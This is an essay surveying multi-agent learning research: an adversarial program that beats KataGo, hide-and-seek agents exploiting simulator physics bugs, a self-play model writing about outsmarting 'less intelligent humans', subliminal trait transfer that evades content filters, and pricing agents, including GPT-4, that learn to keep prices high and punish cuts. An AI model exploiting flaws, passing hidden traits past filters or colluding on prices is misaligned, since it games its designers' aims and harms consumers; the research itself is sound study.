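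### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Tesauro's warning about games without dice came true in Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any professional. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's move in any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move.

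The adversary plays Go poorly, and even amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring, which KataGo does not anticipate. Human experts have learned this strategy and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

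The attack complicates the argument for autocurricula. The adversary learned an effective and very unusual strategy by playing an opponent that never learned from their games, so a partner that adapts is not always necessary. But Wang and colleagues still had to give the adversary a graded series of opponents, starting with an early version of KataGo and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win, because a network with random weights would have lost nearly every game against the final version. The adversary's goal was still to win the game.

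Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun using, was to start some practice games from positions that show the attack. The second was to run nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to learn. The third was to train a new Go program built on a transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's architecture caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

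| Defence | Games won by a new attacker | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that show the attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

After practice from the attack positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, and the nine-round defender beat almost every attack it had trained against. One new attacker won 81% of games against that defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the same ring, and people find all of them about equally easy to stop. The programs had learned to counter particular rings without learning the general principle, which an amateur picks up quickly.

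Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and judges positions the same way may never discover its own weaknesses. This can also cause trouble when agents have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Tseng's team suggests training against populations of different strategies, as AlphaStar did. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding attacks took about 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

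### Hide-and-seek

A Go player can only place a stone or pass. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) gave agents far more freedom, in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each moment the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Both sides lost points for straying too far from the arena, and neither was rewarded specifically for using boxes or ramps. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither side received rewards, so the hiders had time to prepare.

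At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them in place to make shelters. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to counter this by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building.

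Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at that point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surf" to the shelter. This worked because a quirk in the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

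Agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics in other cases too, and some hiders fled the arena behind a shield of boxes. It seems fair to count surfing as a new strategy, because nobody had shown the seekers the mistake in the set-up that made it possible, and they found a use for it only after the hiders had taken away the ramps. One could still call it an artefact of that mistake, and it would be useless in a world with ordinary physics. Agents that learn alone also exploit flaws in their simulators, so this behaviour does not generally require an opponent.

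Baker and colleagues compared their hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no opponents and were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agents without opponents moved boxes a good deal when the researchers singled out box positions for them to explore, but far less when they had to explore everything in the scene. The hide-and-seek agents moved boxes without that guidance, which suggests that competition led them to do so.

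The results still depended heavily on the design. All six stages appeared only when the arena had walls in random places, and without walls the agents reached between two and four. During training, the part of the system that predicted future rewards received information about the entire arena, including what was hidden from the agents. When the researchers withheld the hidden information, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps. In the main experiments all agents shared one set of weights, but agents that learned together with separate weights also went through the six stages, though they needed more practice.

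Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this version of hide-and-seek probably has no new strategies beyond the sixth stage. When they retrained the agents on five other tasks, experience of hide-and-seek helped modestly with three. On tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as agents from later stages.

Two variants of the game provide evidence about the hiders' goals. In one, hiders could also earn points by eating food while out of sight, and they built their shelters around the food, as one would expect if a shelter was only a means to a reward. In the other, hiders had to keep seekers away from food. The researchers expected them to build a large fort, but the hiders instead pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues describe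 this as "completely surprising". The method was unexpected, but the hiders were still doing what their reward encouraged.

### Language models that play themselves

A language model starts self-play with what it learned in pretraining, so a clever move is harder to credit to self-play. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested whether it had improved at unrelated problems. The average score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests, mostly of mathematics. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%.

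Training by self-play has to account for which side the model is playing. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so winning from that side is weaker evidence of good moves. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the running average reward for that role in that game (*b*) from each reward (*R*), and the model learns from the difference, *A* = *R* − *b*. Without this step, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on the other tests fell.

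The study also helps answer whether a learner needs opponents that adapt. Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the model against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a Google model, the learner won no games at first and 62.5% late in training, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. The self-play model kept winning 50% to 52% of games against its own recent versions, so it always had an opponent near its own level. This is decent evidence for the autocurriculum argument, although a larger set of fixed opponents might have narrowed the gap.

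It is unclear whether the model learned new ways to reason. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns in the model's written reasoning. It found that the model divided problems into cases in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of solutions to mathematical problems. The model calculated expected values in 78% of games but in only 28% of the mathematical solutions. Both methods appear in many textbooks, so the model's earlier training data almost certainly included them.

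Other results in the study also suggest that self-play amplified abilities the model already had, which other kinds of training can also draw out. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of matches and the self-play model won 59.5%, but a version with ordinary post-training won 57.6%. At tic-tac-toe, the base model did worse than a player choosing legal moves at random, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to follow the rules. A model that already had extensive training in reasoning gained only 1.4 points on the eight tests after self-play.

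In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model invents its own exercises and solves them. As the setter, it writes a small computer program and an input. As the solver, it works out the output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructs the program from examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The setter's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. An exercise solved in two out of eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.75.

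Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a model with seven billion weights, which already specialised in code, from 40.2% to 50.4% on coding and mathematics tests. This was slightly higher than the scores of similar models trained on thousands of exercises chosen by people. The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to the absence of such exercises, since the model had already been pretrained. A smaller model of the same family gained 5.7 points and a larger one gained over 13, while a Llama model from another developer gained only 3.2. The benefit therefore depended heavily on the starting model.

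The exercises also grew more complex and varied during training, although the reward did not directly measure either quality. Zhao and colleagues say the model optimised these qualities implicitly. But they had instructed it to produce exercises that were difficult, creative and different from earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence that the model developed this tendency on its own.

The same instructions help to explain the study's oddest result. While planning an exercise, the Llama model wrote that it wanted an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function, and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend oversight. The wish to baffle someone came from the researchers, who had told the model to write a hard puzzle for a "test subject" and had described it as an IQ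 test, although the remark sounds like a new and hostile goal when read without that context. The instructions did not supply the contempt for humans, but such contempt is common in fiction and on the internet, so it is more likely to have come from pretraining than from self-play. The reward also did not favour outsmarting the solver completely, since the model would have received nothing for a puzzle that the solver failed on every attempt.

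## What happens when separately trained agents meet

The game-playing programs practised mostly against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Cross-play tests whether what agents learn through self-play is useful outside the group they trained in. The test is hardest when the agents have to cooperate.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine have no labels or order to set one apart.

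In self-play, an agent soon settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, since its copy always pulls the same lever and the other lever pays only 0.9. Which of the nine it picks depends on chance. Two agents from separate training runs therefore match about one time in nine, for an average payment of 0.11.

Suppose instead that a player expects a stranger to pull the 0.9 lever with probability *p*, and otherwise to pick one of the nine at random. The expected payments are:

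- the 0.9 lever: 0.9*p*
- any other lever: (1 − *p*)/9

The 0.9 lever is the better choice whenever the chance that the partner picks it is above 1/9.1, or about 11%. If both players reason this way, both will pick it and each can expect 0.9, about eight times as much as separately trained self-play agents get with each other.

But the 0.9 lever is the best choice only with a stranger who has also prepared for strangers. A partner that learned by self-play never pulls it, so a player who does would earn nothing. Even with a partner who picks among all ten levers at random, the 0.9 lever is slightly worse, earning 0.09 on average against 0.10 for any other. Hu and colleagues accept this, and ask which learning method independent designers should agree on if they can't compare the agents it produces.

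Ordinary self-play trains a policy π to maximise J(π¹, π²), the score when its two halves play together. Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In the lever game, this shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" now matches its partner only one time in nine during training as well, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever, which keeps its label. The designer has to know in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable, which is easy for levers and much harder for road traffic.

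### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in ascending order, for at most 25 points, and lose a life for each card played out of order. A player can use a turn and one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. A pair that reads more into a hint than its literal meaning will do better, so self-play rewards agents for developing codes.

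Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of several methods, varying the network design and the random seed, which determines the chance events in training. With the standard self-play method, agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. Each agent's code worked well with its own copies, but when two different agents played together, one gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

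Since the five colours are interchangeable, Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player, which makes a code tied to one colour useless. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Giving the agents the extra task of predicting which of their own cards they could play or discard raised the score slightly more, to 17.65, when used alone. Using both changes raised it to 22.07. Some private codes still worked despite the shuffling, since an agent could use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

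The agents also played with twenty members of a board game club. People averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with an Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with a self-play agent. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that private codes were a large part of why self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners.

Other-Play worked less well with three players, scoring 23.98 points in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). That paper's method makes an agent interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy, such as random play, had chosen them. A hint then conveys only its literal meaning, and the agent can build further conventions from there in a fixed order. With this method, the gap between self-play and cross-play was much smaller.

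Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues later got even better results with a simpler remedy, described in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). They used an ordinary learning algorithm that also pushes the policy towards higher entropy, H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), with a strength α. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, so a high α keeps the agent from committing early to an arbitrary code. After training, the agent takes its most probable action. In four-player Hanabi with α = 0.01, agents scored 24.59 with their copies and 0.31 with separately trained agents. With α = 0.05 and a modified network, the scores were 24.55 and 24.30.

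Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a high enough α leads every training run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. That policy may not be good. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

### A shared method is also a common origin

These partners had separate weights, but they came from the same method and usually from the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether the details of the code matter in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026). They built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai and kept the eleven that produced competent players. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points when paired, and agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89. So the agreement does not seem to depend on identical code, at least in this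 game.

Partners that learned in a different way are a much harder test. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) paired two-player Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games and with a hobbyists' bot that follows conventions popular among human players. A game scores zero if the players lose all their lives.

| Training method | With its copy | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With the human-convention bot |
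|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play, low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary self-play, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

High entropy almost eliminated the gap between separate runs but did not clearly improve performance with either kind of human-like partner. The agents had learned a convention that their training method reliably produces, and people's conventions are different. Separately trained agents can therefore score almost perfectly together because they share a training method, even if they don't share weights.

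### Diplomacy without human examples

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Nobody can get far alone, because an attack usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's. The support order has to match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess from the moves who will help whom and where.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any data from human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, which involves no alliances, it beat top human players with an average score of 87%. In the seven-player game, equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%. A single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a bot trained on human games, scored 11.0%, while a single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

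DORA did badly among other DORAs too, not only among bots with human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA with a different random seed and put one agent from each run among six copies of the other. The lone agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%. If the game had one best style of play that self-play reliably found, both should have scored close to 14.3%, an equal share among seven players.

The starting point made a large difference. Another agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, far better than DORA, but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Self-play had made it much stronger at the human style of play but had not made it compatible with DORA's style.

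*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that self-play can in principle solve any finite game between two players with directly opposed interests, such as chess or Go. In games where cooperation matters, such as Diplomacy, self-play doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people, even with unlimited computing power. The paper adds that agents trained from scratch and able to message each other freely would almost certainly not end up communicating in English.

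These results partly support the creation view. Self-play produced conventions that nobody supplied, and different runs produced different ones, so the rules and the reward did not determine them. But the conventions seldom worked with separately trained agents, so it is hard to see how separate groups could build on one another's inventions without some further training together.

### Vision networks that learn a common code

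Such training can be short if the agents have already learned something about the world. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, took seven pretrained image-recognition networks, froze their weights, and attached small trainable layers for sending and receiving messages. In each round of this referential game, a sender saw one picture and sent a string of 16 or 64 numbers. The receiver had to pick that picture out of 64 pictures, so random guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time.

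| Partners | Correct, 16 numbers | Correct, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one vision network | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Two different vision networks | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| All seven networks, trained as a group | 96.8% | 98.2% |

With longer messages, partners with different vision networks performed no worse than partners with the same one. The vision networks had been trained separately, but the message layers learned together, so this isn't strictly cross-play. Mahaut and colleagues also had a newcomer learn an existing code while every layer except its own was frozen. It reached at least 90% accuracy in every run with the longer messages, and did so faster than the whole group could have developed a new code.

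The networks had a good deal in common. Six of the seven had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the researchers suspect that different designs extract similar features from images. But pairs whose internal representations were more alike did not communicate significantly better.

Differences between the networks mattered more with unfamiliar pictures. With photographs of celebrities' faces, copies of the same network were right 98.1% of the time and different networks 48.1%. With new kinds of object, the figures were 94.8% and 82.2%. Perhaps copies can use details that only their own vision network registers, whereas a code between different networks is limited to what both register. If so, a common origin mainly helps agents extend their code to unfamiliar things.

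### Language models in a maze

Language models already share English, which might let separately trained models cooperate easily and copies of the same model cooperate almost perfectly. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The models had up to 50 messages to find a route, and both had to agree to every move.

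The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still to go when the pair stops. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. As a baseline, Davidson and colleagues gave both half-maps to one model working alone. Nearly all models did reliably worse when cooperating with a copy of themselves, and the scores of small models distilled from larger ones often fell the most.

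In one failed attempt, two copies of Grok 3 read the same coordinates differently, one taking the row first and the other the column. The mistake was hard to notice because the start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both orders give the same coordinates. The copies used different conventions despite having identical weights because both conventions are common in the training text and a model can produce either.

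Pairing different models sometimes helped and sometimes hurt:

| First speaker | Second speaker | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 |

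Claude Sonnet 4 did far better with a Google model than with itself, so pairing a model with a copy of itself has no general advantage in this task. Which model went first also mattered. When o3 went first, its opening message usually listed every square with its coordinates and requested the missing ones. When the weaker model opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 partly copied that style and planned one step at a time. Two weaker models did considerably better when o3 wrote only the opening message and they did the rest of the task themselves.

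There is some evidence that models from the same family work better together. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy of itself and no better with the stronger GPT-4.1, but up to 0.71 with the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a better partner in general, so belonging to the same family may explain only part of the gain. The odds of any conflict were 0.60 times as high between copies as between different models, but less conflict is not obviously an advantage in a task where each partner has to catch the other's mistakes.

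*The Collaboration Gap* tested models from 2025, in mazes that allowed long conversations in which partners could repair misunderstandings. It is therefore better evidence that copies of a model can fail to cooperate than that copies of today's models would fail.

### Strangers who cannot talk first

Language models that can't converse also face the lever problem. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave them a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they have no agreed code, Bob has an even chance of guessing right from the light, so the pair scores 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees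 5.

Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and both described their choice as the usual or natural one. Gemini 3 Pro applied its code consistently enough to succeed with its copy, but most models did not. Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, as if copies must share a code. The rest of the time it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

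Words can also help agents settle on the same choice when a game's rules alone do not. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01 and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment. Either choice would work if every agent made it. In the cat-and-dog game, a short written principle against arbitrary signals was enough to make the models consistently remove the wall.

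Newer models have done much better in more complicated games. Chirra and colleagues asked them to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. The models had two hours to test the program, but only against itself. On one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooking game, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with partners from other runs. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with their own partners and 137 with those from other runs. Programs by different developers' models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best.

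Much of this success came from the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the self-play score instead, the more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. A strong model can evidently write either a private code or a widely compatible policy, depending on its instructions.

Shared training text probably helps too. In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the human-convention bot before the model was told the bot's conventions, compared with 5.19 for Off-Belief Learning. The models could recall most of those conventions when asked. Giving the model a written description of them raised the score to 20.25. In Overcooked V2, memory of the exact tasks is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard layouts and the programs also worked together on two new ones.

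Chirra and colleagues then trained a neural network by self-play while also rewarding it for matching the actions of such a program, which in effect let a page of text determine which convention self-play would find. The network scored 24.28 with a copy of itself and 21.97 with the human-convention bot, slightly more than that bot scores with itself.

Ordinary chat models show a similar pattern. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models at the card game Hanabi. When two different models played together, their score fell between the scores each got when playing with copies of itself. Agents trained from scratch tend to do far worse with each other than with their own copies. Language models seem to avoid the worst of these failures because they learned from the same human writing.

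### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shared weights matter more when one model learns from another's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass a trait to another through data that had no apparent connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

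1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student then names cats more often. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones. One proposed explanation is that raising the probability of one word in a network unavoidably raises that of some unrelated words, so raising the probability of "cat" slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. If these links depend on a model's particular weights, the same numbers would not make a student with different weights name cats more often.

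The effect seems real but fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers, with one model as both teacher and student, and found strong transmission for two of five animals.

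Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open models depended on LoRA, a training method that uses little compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Transmission was strongest with additions of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when its prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% without that prompt. Llama 3.1 showed no effect even though teacher and student were the same model, so sharing a base model does not guarantee transmission.

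In subliminal learning, a person gave the teacher its preference for cats, and the student acquired it through training, not conversation, so this is also not a case of two agents inventing a preference together. It does show that a model can influence a copy of itself in a way that would not affect a separately trained model, and that a filter for explicit mentions would miss that influence.

### How much common origin explains

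Agents that learn from scratch cooperate well mostly because they were trained together. The standard Hanabi agents scored only about a tenth as much with separately trained partners as with their usual ones. Training together gives agents a reason to choose the same convention, but a shared method, a period of joint practice or a written rule can do the same. Identical weights explain much less of how well language models cooperate. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 misunderstood each other in mazes, as did copies of Grok 3, while programs written by rival companies' models worked together in a simulated kitchen.

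That second result is hard to interpret because the rival models learned from much of the same human writing. A clean test would need capable models trained on unrelated texts, and nobody seems to have built a pair. Until then, successful cooperation between separately trained language models is only modest evidence that they worked something out together.

Copies probably have their largest advantage when a message leaves a lot unsaid, as with the terse messages that instances of one model understood in an incident in July 2026. A common origin may matter less when partners have time to explain themselves or can observe each other's actions, as pricing programs can. None of these experiments found a new final goal. The agents trained from scratch all pursued the score their designers had set, and differed only in how they tried to earn it.

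## Whether separate pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

A shop usually gains by undercutting its rival, so two pricing programs that each maximise their own profit have no obvious reason to cooperate. This makes markets a good place to look for new strategies. Each program can have its own weights and learn from its own sales, and the only information it receives about its rival is the price. If prices stay high anyway, the programs have either learned to keep them high or failed to learn how to compete.

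In economics, tacit collusion means that firms hold prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Some economists use the term only for firms that also punish price cuts and then return to high prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for both high prices and punishment.

### Two programs and a small market

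Their programs used Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every price it can charge. The entry Q(*s*, *p*) estimates the total future profit from charging price *p* in situation *s*. After each period, the program corrects the one entry it has just used:

new Q(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *p*) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

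The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. Calvano and colleagues chose δ = 0.95, so profit one period later counts 95% as much as profit now. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it picks a price at random to learn about those it has rarely tried. In the main experiment, it picked at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

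In the basic market, two firms each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The programs had no access to this formula. Each could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and its memory covered only the last period, so a "situation" was the two prices charged in that period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table.

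If both firms charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these points with the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When both programs settled on one constant price, that price was most often 1.78. At 1.78, the demand formula gives each firm a profit of 0.3230, compared with 0.2229 under competition and 0.3375 under monopoly. So Δ = (0.3230 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 87%. Δ averaged 85% over the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment.

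### What happens after a forced price cut

High prices could still be a mistake by the programs. Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning programs restricted output even when they had no memory and no concern for the future, so they could not have been deterring rivals. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched what both did next.

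Suppose both charge 1.78 and one has to cut to 1.58:

1. In the period of the cut, the cheater's profit rises from 0.323 to about 0.355, because it takes customers from its rival.
2. In the next period the rival cuts its own price by 13%, to about 1.55. The cheater, now free to choose again, also charges about 1.55. Each earns roughly 0.254.
3. Both then raise their prices step by step, and in most cases the punishment is over after five to seven periods.

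The algorithm that was forced to cut its price gained 0.032 once and lost 0.069 in the next period. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Small cuts are even more informative. When the researchers forced a cut of only four cents, to 1.74, both programs still dropped to about 1.55 in the next period. One would expect this of a punishment, but a system that merely drifts back to its resting point after a nudge would not first move much further away from it.

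Two controls support the same conclusion. Programs without memory can't punish, and their profit gains were small. Punishment doesn't deter programs with little patience, and the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as patience (δ) fell to 0.35. (It rose slightly at lower values, which the researchers attributed to a side effect on the speed of learning.) The programs priced more or less competitively when that was the only sensible strategy, so they had not simply failed to learn to compete.

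This is a strong case by the criteria for novelty. The programs had no examples to copy, the reward had no term for punishment, and a seller can punish only if it has a rival. But the strategy was new only to the programs, because economists had described such strategies long before.

### How far the objections reach

The programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings they needed 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

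The second reply is weaker than it looks, because when the researchers paired programs that had learned with different partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The Hanabi agents' private codes similarly failed with unfamiliar partners. But the new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so practice with one rival shortened learning with the next.

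Other critics attribute the high prices to how the programs are designed to learn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this dispute. Some economists have shown that programs that explore too little can get stuck at high prices that look like collusion. Others found that prices may be competitive if a program also learns what it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

The point about exploration applies less to this experiment. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and the gain stayed between 70% and 90%. The gain tended to be higher with more exploration, at least up to a point. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average the programs' profit was only 0.2% below what was possible.

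The point about what a program learns from is harder to answer. It means that interaction between learners does not always lead to collusion, and that the programmer's choice of learning rule may determine whether it does. The number of firms also matters, though less than one might expect. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used decisions at brand headquarters to isolate adoption that did not depend on the individual station.

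A working paper from Assad's team put the rise in margins after adoption at 9%, but only where a station had competitors. The comparison between markets with exactly two stations is the most useful:

| Stations that adopted the software | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +28% |

Stations with no competitor did not profit from the software, and neither did lone adopters, though both should have if it were just better at judging what drivers will pay. The results fit collusion better, but they don't establish it, because the researchers could not see the software or force a station to cut its price. Two programs that match each other's price changes within minutes might also make undercutting unprofitable, even if neither had learned to punish it. The German evidence makes it more plausible that something like the laboratory result happens in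 real markets, but it is weak evidence on whether the programs developed the strategy themselves.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can keep prices high without hundreds of thousands of periods of play. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in nearly the same market. In each of 300 periods, each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer program.

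Prices ended up above the competitive level under both instructions the researchers compared. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, about 55% of the way from the competitive profit (22.29) to the monopoly profit (33.75).

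The extra sentence gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first instruction whether a lower price sells more, they said yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed which of several familiar ideas the model acted on, as the amplification view would predict.

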